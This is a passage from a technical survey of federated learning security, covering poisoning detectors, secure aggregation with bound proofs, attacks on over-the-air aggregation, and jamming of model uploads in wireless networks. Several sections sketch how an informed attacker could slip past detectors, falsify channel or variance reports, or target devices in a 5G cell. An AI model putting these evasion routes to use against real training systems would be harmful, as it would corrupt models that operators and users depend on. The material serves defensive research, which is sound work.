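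In each round, the server scales the devices' prediction errors so that they add up to 1. It then averages each device's scaled errors over ten rounds to get a score, and runs a statistical test for whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, the server divides the devices into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores, and restarts the training.

In the main tests, 28% of devices were compromised. On CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored it to 65.9%. The backdoor version of *A Little Is Enough* worked 95.2% of the time without FLDetector and 1.8% with it.

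The method still needs a robust aggregation rule for any attackers it misses. In a test with handwritten digits and plain averaging, it missed three of the 28 devices performing model replacement, and their backdoor worked 99.6% of the time. Detection also became less accurate with more attackers or larger differences between devices' data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, accuracy started to fall above 20 compromised devices for *A Little Is Enough* and above 30 for Fang and colleagues' attack.

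An attacker who knows about FLDetector can add a penalty for straying from the predicted update. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried this with model replacement, the server identified fewer devices correctly, but the backdoor rarely worked because the penalty weakened it.

The tests didn't include an attacker that behaves consistently from round to round. In the one-parameter example, a device that sent −1.0 every round would differ from the prediction by only 0.2, and by less as the model converged. PoisonedFL, the attack from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), pushes the model in the same direction across rounds, so a consistency check might not catch it.

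Like momentum, FLDetector needs the same devices to take part round after round, and in the experiments they all did. An honest device could also become unpredictable when its data change suddenly, for example when a vehicle drives into snow.

### Clustering around known honest devices

A compromised device can behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust, so the number of harmful updates varies. A detector that always splits the updates into two groups will remove honest devices in rounds without an attack. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a clustering method that doesn't fix the number of groups. The method requires at least two devices known to be honest.

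The server first reduces the updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most. It then measures the distances between the updates from known honest devices and chooses one of the shorter distances as a radius. Updates with enough neighbours within that radius form clusters. The server keeps the cluster that contains the known honest updates, or the nearest cluster if they fall outside all of them. It drops any update from that cluster that is more than three times the radius away from a known honest update. This prevents attackers from forming a chain of closely spaced updates that leads away from the honest ones.

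Updates from honest devices with unusual data may not fall in any cluster. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. The server then clusters the updates again with these points included, so that an isolated update can join the cluster through them. It discards the artificial points and averages the remaining updates with equal weights, so a device gains nothing by overstating its data size. In the one test that isolated the network's effect, removing it from a news recommendation system lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while skipping the reduction to two dimensions lowered it by about 0.7.

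The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained by 20 devices. Compromised devices could switch between honest and harmful updates, so the percentages give the maximum share of harmful updates in a round. FLGuardian is another defence based on clustering.

| Defence | No attack | *A Little Is Enough*, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | *A Little Is Enough*, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
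| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

These results for FLTrust are far worse than those of Mouri and colleagues, who found that the same two attacks lowered its accuracy by less than 9 points with 20% of devices compromised. The tests differ in several ways, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Noise may contribute to it. Each device in the EnCAgg test sent a gradient from a single batch of data, which makes honest updates noisy, and a disguised attack scores relatively well when honest updates are noisy.

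EnCAgg's result with 60% of devices compromised is less impressive than it looks, because the method allows the server to know up to half of the honest devices in advance. Eight of the 20 devices were honest, so a server that knew four of them could ignore the other 16 devices and train with those four. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't compare EnCAgg with this simple alternative. An attacker who compromised one of the known devices would also control part of the reference.

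One test used an attacker who knows the method and every honest update, and who hides changes in the directions the server ignores. With 60% of devices compromised, the model still reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for FLTrust. The attacker can hide only limited changes because the server examines the two directions with the most variation. If several attackers make a large change in the same ignored direction, it becomes one of those two.

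### Testing each model on reserve signals

Wang and colleagues built USD-FL to stop compromised devices that train on perturbed radio signals. The server holds 500 clean signals, covering eight of the ten modulation types, and assesses each device by how its model behaves on them.

For each signal, a model produces one raw score, called a logit, per modulation type before converting the scores into probabilities. The server compares the scores from each pair of devices using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest total difference possible when the numbers in one list are matched with those in the other. If the lists are equally long, the server can compute this by sorting both and adding up the differences between numbers in the same positions.

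Suppose three models score the same signal as (5, 1, 0), (0, 5, 1) and (8, 1, 0). Compared position by position, the first two differ by 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. But their 1-Wasserstein distance is zero, because both lists contain 0, 1 and 5. The third list is at a 1-Wasserstein distance of 3 from each of them. This distance compares only the values of the scores, regardless of which type each score belongs to.

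Wang and colleagues expected compromised devices to produce similar patterns in different orders. In an example with four devices, the two compromised ones were 0.014 apart, and each was at least 0.038 from either honest device. Ordinary distance measures did not group the devices correctly.

The distances alone don't show which group is compromised, so the server also measures accuracy on the reserve signals. If the current shared model has accuracy $a_t$ and the average distance between devices is $d_t$, the server excludes every device whose model scores below

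$$a_t - \gamma_t, \qquad \gamma_t = A\log(B d_t),$$

with the margin $\gamma_t$ limited to between 0.3 and 0.4. If the shared model classifies 70% of the reserve signals correctly, the threshold is somewhere between 30% and 40%. It rises as the model improves. The server averages the models that pass, weighted by data size, and sends the result to all devices, including those it excluded. A device can therefore return in the next round.

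The distance affects the margin less than the design suggests. Wang and colleagues set $A = 5$, so if the logarithm is natural, an increase of about 2% in the average distance moves the margin from its minimum to its maximum. The margin therefore behaves almost as if it had only two values, and they don't compare it with a fixed margin. They also set $B$ to $10^{-7}$ for identical data distributions and $10^{-5}$ for heterogeneous data. Choosing $B$ thus requires knowing roughly how much the devices' data differ, although the method doesn't require knowing how many devices are compromised.

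In the main test, three of ten devices started training on strongly perturbed signals after round 25. Wang and colleagues compared USD-FL with the median, the trimmed mean, and two defences that first remove the devices with the highest error and loss on the reserve signals. The table shows final accuracy for a server that knew how many devices were compromised and when the attack began, and for one that knew neither.

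| Defence | Identical data, informed server | Heterogeneous data, informed server | Identical data, uninformed server | Heterogeneous data, uninformed server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USD-FL | 74.1% | 62.5% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Error and loss filter, then median | 73.0% | 57.7% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Error and loss filter, then trimmed mean | 73.1% | 56.9% | 52.1% | 39.2% |
| Median | 65.1% | 48.1% | 40.1% | 25.3% |
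| Trimmed mean | 63.8% | 48.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

USD-FL leads the best alternative by 22 to 23 points when the server is uninformed, but by only 1 to 5 points when it is informed. The test setup may explain part of the larger gap. A server can apply the median in every round without either piece of information, yet the median lost 25 points on identical data when the server didn't know when the attack began. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the missing information changed the server's use of the median. USD-FL's advantage also disappeared on identical data when attackers mixed several kinds and strengths of perturbation, with USD-FL and both filters reaching about 73%.

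The USD-FL experiments didn't include an attacker who knows about the defense. Such an attacker could estimate the shared model's accuracy from its own copy and send a model nearly 30 points less accurate, which would still pass. If this lowered the shared model's accuracy by ten points, the next threshold would also fall by about ten points. An attacker could instead reduce accuracy only on the two modulation types missing from the reserve signals, or insert a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean signals unchanged.

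### Noisy sensors and false alarms

Detectors also exclude some honest devices. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues' tests, FLDetector wrongly flagged between 0% and 22% of honest devices, and did worst with plain averaging. False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. If ten of 1,000 devices are compromised, a detector that catches all ten but flags 10% of honest devices removes 99 honest devices along with the ten compromised ones.

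Against strong perturbations, USD-FL excluded no honest devices when their data were identically distributed and 0.3% of them when the data were heterogeneous. The filters based on error and loss excluded 11% to 13%. Against weak perturbations on heterogeneous data, USD-FL excluded 12.6% of honest devices and the filters excluded 26% to 27%. In that test, the median and trimmed mean did slightly worse than no defence, so losing honest contributions can do more harm than the attack.

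In radio networks, poor receivers can cause false alarms. Noise hides the differences between modulation types, so a model trained on noisy signals makes more mistakes on clean ones. If an honest sensor's receiver adds as much random noise as an attacker would, the two devices train on equivalent data and send equivalent models. No detector can then distinguish the devices using one model from each, so any detector that accepts the honest sensor also accepts the attacker.

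Wang and colleagues' experiment hardly tests their claim that USD-FL distinguishes noisy devices from poisoned ones. All the honest signals had an SNR of 8 or 10 dB, and the heterogeneous devices differed mainly in which modulation types they held.

*Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta et al., 2022) distinguishes unreliable devices from malicious ones. Its detector, MUD-HoG, uses each device's history of gradients and can handle networks in which up to 47.5% of devices are malicious and 10% are unreliable. An operator could then repair or recalibrate a faulty sensor instead of banning it.

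Devices that have just joined can also fail a test because their models haven't yet adapted to the shared one. Wang and colleagues give new devices a lower threshold. This improved accuracy by at least 3 points on heterogeneous data when 10% or 30% of devices changed every ten rounds. An attacker could exploit the lower threshold by leaving and rejoining as a new device.

### Where the clean data come from

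Clean data are easiest to obtain when ordinary people can produce or label them. Cao and colleagues report that Google asked employees to type with Gboard to create such data for its word-prediction model, and they suggest hiring people to label a few digits. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) build a reference model from a public dataset and use it to check model updates in tasks involving heart recordings and human activity recognition. Public data are inexpensive, but an attacker may have poisoned them too.

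For signal classification, an operator could transmit known modulation types and record them, so labeling them would take almost no effort. But the recordings would reflect the operator's receiver and channel, not those in the field. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their reserve signals from the same dataset as the training signals. Cao and colleagues sampled FLTrust's clean data from the pool used for the devices, which a real server couldn't do.

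USD-FL can exclude many honest devices when its reserve signals are missing some classes. On heterogeneous data with strong perturbations, it excluded 0.3% of honest devices when the reserve covered eight modulation types, 17.7% when it covered six and 35% when it covered two. A device trained on five types scores badly if the few types in the reserve aren't among them. This is a serious problem for a network meant to learn about signals the operator hasn't collected.

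FLTrust's clean dataset was useful even though it was too small to train a good model on its own. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%. When the devices also took part in training, the error rate was 5% without an attack and at most 6% under the attacks tested.

### When the server can't see individual updates

All the detectors above need each device's update or model. Secure aggregation hides these because an update can reveal information about the data used to compute it. In the usual design, from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), every pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. One device adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

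Suppose devices A, B and C have the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A adds 40 and B subtracts it, C adds 15 and A subtracts it, and B adds 22 and C subtracts it. The server receives 25.9, −17.0 and −5.9. None of these values is useful individually, but they add up to the correct total of 3.0. Real systems use random numbers from a very large range and wrap the results around, as on a clock, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. They also let the remaining devices help remove the masks of any device that drops out. For 1,024 devices and about a million 16-bit parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues report that each device sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

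If C sends −20 instead of 1.1, the server sees only the total, −18.1. It can't clip C's update, compare the update's direction with a clean one, or test C's model.

### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A device can prove that its update meets a condition, such as having a total length below 2, without revealing the update. The device first sends a commitment, which hides the update's values and prevents the device from changing them later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden values meet the condition. The server checks the proof and learns nothing else about the update.

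*RoFL* (2021), by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, adds such proofs to secure aggregation to limit an update's length or its largest entry. The proofs require a commitment for every parameter. A typical commitment takes at least 32 bytes, while an ordinary parameter takes four, so a 4 MB upload grows to at least 32 MB. Sending it at 1 MB/s, the speed McMahan and colleagues expected from phones, takes more than half a minute instead of four seconds.

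Bell, Gascón and colleagues report that *ACORN* (2023) needs less than a thirtieth of the communication per device that earlier work needed, and only about 10% more than secure aggregation without the check. Computation is still slow. Each device needs up to 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters, so a model with a million parameters would take up to about five minutes per round if the time grows in proportion. A battery-powered sensor would probably need longer.

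*EIFFeL* (2022), by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, can enforce other checks, including FLTrust's comparison of an update's direction with that of a trusted one. Devices split their updates into secret shares and check one another's updates using these shares. In a test with 100 devices, 10% of them compromised, a digit classifier was as accurate as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. But each device sends shares to all the others, so its communication grows with both the number of devices and the size of the model.

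A newer system, RiseFL, reduces computation by checking the update along a set of random directions instead of checking every parameter. The probability that it misses an overlong update is very small. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), who developed RiseFL, report that devices finish their computations up to 28 times faster than with ACORN, 53 times faster than with RoFL and 164 times faster than with EIFFeL.

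A proof of length stops model replacement but not a disguised update. In the example with a million parameters, honest updates have a length of about 10.2 and the attacker's shifted mean has a length of only 5.4, so the shifted mean would pass any limit that honest devices can meet. An update from a device that trained honestly on flipped labels would also pass, because the proof covers the numbers the device sends and not the data it trained on.

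## Attacks on updates that are added together in the radio channel

Like secure aggregation, over-the-air aggregation hides individual updates, though as a side effect of saving bandwidth rather than by design. It also weights each update by how strongly its signal arrives.

### How the channel adds updates

Each device sends the parameters of its update one after another, as the amplitudes of an analog signal. For one parameter, the server receives

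$$y = \sum_k h_k a_k g_k + z,$$

where $g_k$ is the value from device $k$, $a_k$ the factor by which the device scales its signal, $h_k$ the channel coefficient and $z$ the noise. Both $a_k$ and $h_k$ are complex numbers, whose size gives a signal's strength and whose angle gives its phase. If every device chooses $a_k$ so that $h_k a_k$ equals the same number $c$, the server receives $c$ times the sum of the values, plus noise. It divides by $c$ and by the number of devices to get the average.

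If 100 devices each send a million parameters, they need 100 million symbols when they take turns, but only one million when they transmit simultaneously and the channel adds their updates. Because the devices must all reach the same receiver, or a coordinated set of receivers, *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang, 2025) describes the method as most natural for a single cell, a factory floor or a platoon of vehicles.

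As with secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't apply rules such as the median and Krum directly. Cryptographic proofs of an update's norm wouldn't help much, because each device would have to send its commitments separately, which takes more bandwidth than uploading the update.

When updates are added together in the radio channel, a compromised device's transmit power and channel limit its influence, whereas in a digital upload it can write any number. The outcome of an attack therefore depends on how strong the attacker's signal is compared with the honest devices' signals.

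### Channel inversion and full power

Most designs for over-the-air aggregation use channel inversion. Each device divides its signal by its channel coefficient, so that all signals arrive with equal strength and phase. A device with a weak channel can't exceed its maximum power, so the others lower their power until their signals arrive no stronger than its signal.

Suppose ten devices can each transmit with an amplitude of at most 1. Nine are honest and each sends +1. One of these has a channel gain of 0.1, and the other eight have a gain of 0.8. The tenth is an attacker with a gain of 1. Under channel inversion, the weakest device transmits at full amplitude and its signal arrives at 0.1, while the other eight reduce their amplitude to 0.125 so that theirs also arrive at 0.1. The honest total is 0.9. The attacker ignores channel inversion and sends −1 at full amplitude, so the server receives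 −0.1 and moves the model in the wrong direction. If the honest devices also transmitted at full amplitude, their total would be 6.5, and the attacker could only reduce it to 5.5.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed this use of full power in *BEV-SGD* and called it best effort voting. They first worked out what they describe as the strongest attack. When the learning rate is small, an attacker slows training most by pushing against the true gradient, so it computes its own gradient correctly, reverses the sign and transmits the result at maximum power. Attackers who pooled their gradients could do more harm, because a single device's gradient contains random error that uses up some of its transmit power. The analysis covers only attempts to stop the model from converging, not backdoors.

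If all devices have the same power limit and the same average channel quality, full power withstands this attack as long as fewer than half the devices are compromised. For channel inversion with $U$ devices, Fan and colleagues give a limit of $U/(1+\sqrt{\pi U})$, which allows one attacker among ten devices. Their own convergence condition actually rearranges to

$$N < \frac{U}{1+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\pi U}},$$

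where $N$ is the number of attackers, and this allows two. By the corrected formula, channel inversion tolerates ten attackers among 100 devices but only 34 among 1,000. The tolerated share shrinks because the weakest of many channels is likely to be very weak.

Fan and colleagues simulated ten devices training a small network on MNIST digits over randomly fading channels, at an SNR of 10 dB. Without an attack, channel inversion did about as well as error-free transmission, while full power lost 2%. With one attacker on the weakest channel, both methods converged at suitable learning rates, but only full power converged at the highest rate tested. With one attacker on the strongest channel, channel inversion failed even at low learning rates, while full power still converged. With randomly chosen attackers, both methods converged when there were fewer than four, but only full power converged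 when there were four.

The comparison overstates the advantage of full power, because many systems that use channel inversion leave out devices with very weak channels. If the device with a gain of 0.1 stays silent in the example, the signals from the other eight can all arrive at a strength of 0.8. The attack then reduces their total from 6.4 to 5.4, almost the same as with full power. In their simulations, Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues use a cutoff that silences about 18% of devices in a typical round. With that cutoff, the reasoning behind the formula above gives a tolerance of about 29% of devices, whatever the size of the network.

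Transmitting at full power also gives devices unequal influence. In the example, a device with a gain of 0.8 counts eight times as much as the one with a gain of 0.1. This matters little if all the devices hold similar data, which Fan and colleagues assume. But if the only vehicle that drives on snow is always at the edge of the cell, the model will learn little from its data.

*Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that transmitting at full power strengthens the honest signals but does not remove the harmful one. In the example, the attacker's −1 is still part of the 5.5. An attacker with a better transmitter could also overpower the honest devices, and an amplitude of 7 would be enough to do so in the example.

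### Random groups with a time slot each

The server can recover some information about who sent what by splitting the devices into groups. Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, call their version ROTAF. In every round, the server randomly assigns devices to groups and gives each group its own time slot. The devices in a group transmit at the same time, so the server receives one average per group. It then combines these averages with the geometric median. Devices with a late slot can keep training while they wait.

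Suppose 100 devices form ten groups of ten. Four of the devices are attackers that send −20, and the honest devices all send 1.0. If each attacker lands in a different group, four group averages fall to −1.1 and six stay at 1.0, so the geometric median is 1.0. A fifth attacker could corrupt half the groups, and the median would no longer be reliable. The guarantee therefore requires the number of attackers to be less than half the number of groups.

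Using more groups lets ROTAF tolerate more attackers but takes more time. If a share $\alpha$ of $N$ devices is compromised, ROTAF needs more than $2\alpha N$ groups, so it can be at most $1/(2\alpha)$ times as fast as separate uploads. This limit is 10 times as fast if 5% of devices are compromised and 2.5 times if 20% are.

In *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation* (Sifaou and Li, 2021), 100 devices in 20 groups trained a linear digit classifier. Nine devices, the most that 20 groups can tolerate, sent random noise instead of updates. Plain averaging failed, but the paper's grouped method, ROTAF, converged quickly. In later tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ROTAF did almost as well under this attack as without one.

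The geometric median's guarantee is weak near the limit, as it is with individual updates. Sifaou and Li's proof also applies only to a class of simple loss functions that excludes those of neural networks.

Heterogeneous data was a bigger problem than the attacks, so Sifaou and Li added a resampling step, similar to bucketing, that averages two or three randomly chosen group updates before the geometric median is computed. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST with 20 groups.

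| Attackers | Heterogeneous data, no resampling | Heterogeneous data, averages of two | Heterogeneous data, averages of three | Identical distributions, no resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 90.3% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 92.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 95.3% |

On heterogeneous data, accuracy was slightly higher with attackers than without them. These results therefore measure how much accuracy the geometric median loses on such data, and how much of that loss resampling recovers, better than they measure resistance to attack. Resampling also lowers the number of attackers for which the proof holds. With 20 groups, the limit falls from nine to four for averages of two and to three for averages of three, so the test with five attackers exceeded both lower limits.

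Sifaou and Li tested random noise, flipped labels and copies of an honest device's update, but no attack designed to stay within the normal spread of updates. Grouping may help such an attack. Averages of five updates vary less than single updates by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, so the largest shift an attacker can hide among them is smaller by the same factor. But each attacker now affects one of 20 group averages instead of one of 100 updates, a share five times as large. If the server took a plain average of what it received, the hidden shift would move the result about 2.2 times as far as without groups.

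A more basic problem is that the guarantee assumes each attacker corrupts only one group, but the radio channel does not prevent a device from transmitting outside its own time slot. A compromised device that transmitted in every group's slot could corrupt all the groups, and the server would have no direct way to tell which device had done it.

### The geometric median computed in the channel

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to compute the geometric median of individual updates without separating them. As in Pillutla and colleagues' version for secure aggregation, the server broadcasts its current guess $z$, and each device calculates the Weiszfeld weight $v_k$ of its own model $w_k$. All devices then transmit $v_k w_k$ and $v_k$ together. The channel adds up each quantity across devices, and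 the server divides the sum of $v_k w_k$ by the sum of $v_k$ to get its next guess.

When $v_k w_k$ is very large, a device may need more than its maximum power, which would force the other devices to transmit at lower power. Huang and colleagues let such a device send a weaker, distorted version of its signal instead of excluding the device.

In the simulations, 50 devices trained a linear classifier on MNIST. The attackers either flipped labels or set their models to reverse the average. The over-the-air version resisted both attacks and did only slightly worse than the same method without a radio channel, though the gap widened as the number of attackers grew.

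In these tests, the attackers falsified their models but not their weights. The weights are the weak point, both here and under secure aggregation. Suppose the server's current guess is 0 and five devices hold the values from the earlier example, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −20. Each weight is 1 divided by the distance from the guess, so the honest weights are about 1.11, 1.00, 0.91 and 0.77, and the attacker's correct weight is 0.05. The weighted average is then 0.78. If the attacker uses a weight of 0.2 instead, it contributes −4, which cancels the four honest contributions of 1 each. The result is 0, the same as the last guess, so the calculation stops there. For this, the attacker's signal has to arrive only four times as strongly as each honest one, compared with ten times in the channel-inversion example.

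Every repetition also takes another transmission. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 repetitions per round, but beyond 50, the 50 devices could have uploaded their models separately in less time. The method saves bandwidth only if a few repetitions are enough, as they were in Pillutla and colleagues' experiments.

The table compares the methods for a network of 100 devices.

| Method | Transmission slots per round | Attackers tolerated | Main condition |
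|---|---|---|---|
| Channel inversion without a cutoff | 1 | 10 | Attackers have the same power limit and average channel quality |
| Full power | 1 | 49 | Attackers have the same power limit and average channel quality |
| ROTAF with 20 groups | 20 | 9 | Attackers transmit only in their own slots |
| Geometric median in the channel | 1 per repetition | 49 | Devices calculate their weights honestly |
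| Separate uploads and a geometric median | 100 | 49 | None about the radio channel |

The tolerances mean different things. With full-power transmission, the averaged update still points in roughly the right direction, but it includes the attackers' contributions. ROTAF limits the error no matter how large the values from the corrupted groups are.

### Groups that isolate suspected attackers

Random grouping spreads attackers across many groups, where they spoil the contributions of honest devices. Yao and colleagues instead try to put suspected attackers in the same group. Their method, FedSAC, gives the server a small clean dataset, as FLTrust does. The server trains on it and rejects any group whose combined update differs too much in direction from the server's own. Each device's reputation rises or falls depending on whether its group passes. After ten rounds, the server starts treating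 the devices with the lowest reputations as attackers, gives them zero weight and groups them together. It sorts the rest by channel strength and weight, so that a device with a weak channel holds back only devices with similarly weak channels.

The simulations used 40 devices, six of them compromised, and each device held data from a single class. On CIFAR-10, FedSAC was about 6 to 7 points more accurate than random grouping under three simple attacks, and it needed less than half as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. When both methods had the same total transmission time, FedSAC did best with two groups and random grouping with five. Sorting devices by channel strength without the reputations and adjusted weights helped little on CIFAR-10 and could reduce accuracy, because honest devices with channels similar to an attacker's were repeatedly placed in the attacker's group.

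FedSAC requires the number of compromised devices to be known. Each device must also report the length of its gradient, which affects the device's weight and reputation, and none of the three attacks falsified that report. Like ROTAF, FedSAC relies on attackers keeping to their assigned slots.

None of these experiments included a backdoor. A newer paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026), proposes a two-stage robust aggregation scheme against backdoor attacks. It cites two earlier methods, from 2023 and 2025, that detect attacks by inserting dummy samples or symbols into the transmission. If the server knows what the dummies should add up to, a different total reveals interference. A compromised device that can tell the dummies from the real parameters could avoid detection by sending the dummies correctly and altering only the parameters.

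### Channel knowledge, timing and honest reports

Fan and colleagues, Sifaou and Li, and Huang and colleagues all assume that every device knows its channel perfectly. Phase errors are especially harmful because the server reads only the part of the signal that arrives in phase. A device with a phase error of $\theta$ contributes $\cos\theta$ times the value it meant to send. An error of 60° halves its contribution, and an error of 180° reverses the sign, so an honest device has the same effect as a sign-flipping attacker. Devices that transmit at full power don't need to know their channel gains, but they still need to correct their phase.

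Measuring the channels uses some of the bandwidth saved. According to *Majority Vote Compressed Sensing* (2025), devices can't easily attach the usual known preamble to a simultaneous transmission, and giving each device a separate slot for its preamble makes the method much less efficient. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) adds that this overhead grows with the number of devices, and that measurement errors distort both channel inversion and the choice of which devices to leave out. It argues that large systems don't need power control based on perfect, up-to-date channel knowledge, because adding devices reduces the effect of channel noise.

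An attacker can also falsify channel measurements. *Private Wireless Federated Learning with Anonymous Over-the-Air Computation* (2020) describes a curious server that understates channel quality so that devices transmit with more power or add less of the noise that protects their privacy. A compromised device could similarly disrupt channel inversion by understating its own gain. If it pretended to have a gain of 0.01 in the ten-device example, the honest devices would lower their signals to match, and their total would fall from 0.9 to 0.09. A cutoff for weak channels would prevent this, because the system would ignore the device when choosing the common signal level.

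The devices must also be synchronised. According to Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues, they must transmit in the same slot, their symbols must line up on arrival, and their carrier frequencies and phases must stay stable throughout the transmission. At a carrier frequency of 3.5 GHz, an error of 10 Hz is only about three parts in a billion, but it makes a device's phase drift through a full turn every tenth of a second. Sending a million parameters at a million symbols per second takes one second, so this device would add to the total for half of that time and subtract from it for the other half.

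Some designs let devices transmit at constant power without knowing their channels. The server in these designs has many antennas, so the distortions tend to average out. In one simulation by Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues, with 30 devices, such a scheme needed at least 20 server antennas to reach 80% accuracy on MNIST.

BEV-SGD also relies on honest reports. Before each round, every device tells the server the mean and variance of its gradient. The server averages these reports, and the devices use the averages to scale their signals. Suppose nine honest devices report a variance of 1 and an attacker reports 991. The average is 100, so the honest devices divide their values by 10 and transmit at a tenth of the amplitude they could use. In the full-power example, their total falls from 6.5 to 0.65, and the attacker's −1 again reverses the direction of the model's update.

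Fan and colleagues assume that attackers would report the true values, because a false one would stand out when all the devices hold similar data. But in their method the server averages the reports without checking them. Since it receives each report separately, it could take the median instead, which in this example would be 1. When the devices' data are less similar, the variances from honest devices differ more, so an attacker could exaggerate without standing out. Sifaou and Li suggest avoiding such reports by having the server estimate the scaling factor from its own small dataset.

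### Beyond simulation

Fan, Sifaou, Huang, Yao and their colleagues all simulated the radio channel. Researchers have built prototypes of over-the-air aggregation, including one from 2021 that Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues cite. But most wireless networks send digital packets and are designed to keep devices' signals apart, so adopting the method would take more than a software update. According to *Out-of-Air Computation* (2026), purely analog versions may also need dedicated modulators on every device, which raises the cost.

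Digital versions would be easier to deploy. In one, each device sends only the sign of each gradient value, and the server takes the majority sign. An attacker can't exaggerate a value in this scheme, but it can still gain extra votes by transmitting at higher power than the honest devices.

Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues list robust rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median among the open problems for over-the-air aggregation. They also describe hybrid networks in which some devices transmit together and others use ordinary digital links. The server could apply the usual robust rules and detectors to the digital uploads, or move a device to a digital link to inspect its updates.

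## Jamming the exchange of models

When devices upload their updates as ordinary digital packets, an outsider with a transmitter can stop the packets from arriving, though it can't add to the numbers they carry. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies at the same time. If the signal is ten times as strong as the background noise at the receiver, and the jamming arrives as strongly as the signal, the ratio of signal to noise plus jamming falls from 10 dB to about −0.4 dB. The receiver then finds more errors than it can correct and discards the packet. The attacker doesn't need a compromised device or a copy of the model, and encryption doesn't prevent the attack.

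Uplink jamming disrupts the base station's receiver and keeps a device's update out of the round. Downlink jamming disrupts the device's receiver, so the device misses the new shared model. If the device keeps training its outdated copy and uploads the result, the server averages in an update based on an earlier round's model.

### Which device to jam

*Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) simulated ten sensors that learned to tell BPSK signals from QPSK ones. After 100 rounds without an attack, the model classified 94.4% of signals correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Jamming one device, chosen to do the most damage, reduced accuracy to 84.8% on the uplink and 63.1% on the downlink. Jamming some of the other devices did not reduce accuracy.

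The attacker ranks the devices by how accurate their local models would be without an attack. On the uplink it jams those with poor local models, probably because these devices receive unusual signals that the shared model can't learn to classify without their updates. On the downlink it jams devices with good local models. These devices can still reach the server, so the attack corrupts useful updates instead of blocking them.

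The downlink attack works only if the attacker keeps jamming the same device. Accuracy fell to 63.1% with a fixed target but was still 93.5% when the target changed during training. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) A device that misses one shared model catches up when it receives the next, but if it never receives one, it trains its own model separately and the server keeps averaging the two. In McMahan and colleagues' test with digit-recognition networks, averages of networks that had started from different parameters performed poorly, which suggests why this does so much damage.

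A server could prevent most of this by numbering the rounds and rejecting any update based on an old model. Downlink jamming would then only remove the device's update, as uplink jamming does. The worst result of removing updates in this simulation was 84.8%.

Even the uplink figure depends on the jammer knowing the right target from the start. In a more practical version of the attack, which began after three rounds, uplink jamming left accuracy at 91.4%. The network was also very small. If a server picks ten of 100 devices at random each round, a jammer that follows one device has something to block in only about a tenth of the rounds.

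### Jamming a real 5G cell

To keep jamming one device, an attacker has to recognise its transmissions. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) showed how to do this on a 5G testbed with three devices. A 5G base station broadcasts a scheduling record for every transmission, giving the device's temporary identifier, its share of the frequencies and the amount of data. These records are never encrypted, so anyone with a software-defined radio can decode them. The identifiers change over time, but Shuvo and colleagues matched all eight identifiers in a ten-minute recording to the right devices using only the timing of the records.

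They could also tell what kind of neural network the devices were training, because networks differ in the size of their updates and the time they take to train. Five minutes of records were enough to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no errors.

They then jammed the uplink of chosen devices. When the server waited for every device, the attack cost time but almost no accuracy:

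| Model | Normal round | Jammed round | Increase in total training time | Final accuracy without jamming | Final accuracy with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 44 s | 243 s | 152% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Recurrent | 26 s | 195 s | 157% | 91.8% | 90.5% |

In asynchronous training, where the server applied each update as it arrived, jamming no longer stalled the server but delayed or blocked updates. A short burst raised the convolutional model's loss, which recovered within a few updates, while continuous jamming kept the loss far above normal. After one short burst, the recurrent model's loss kept rising for about 15 more updates. It eventually returned almost to normal, and final accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming.

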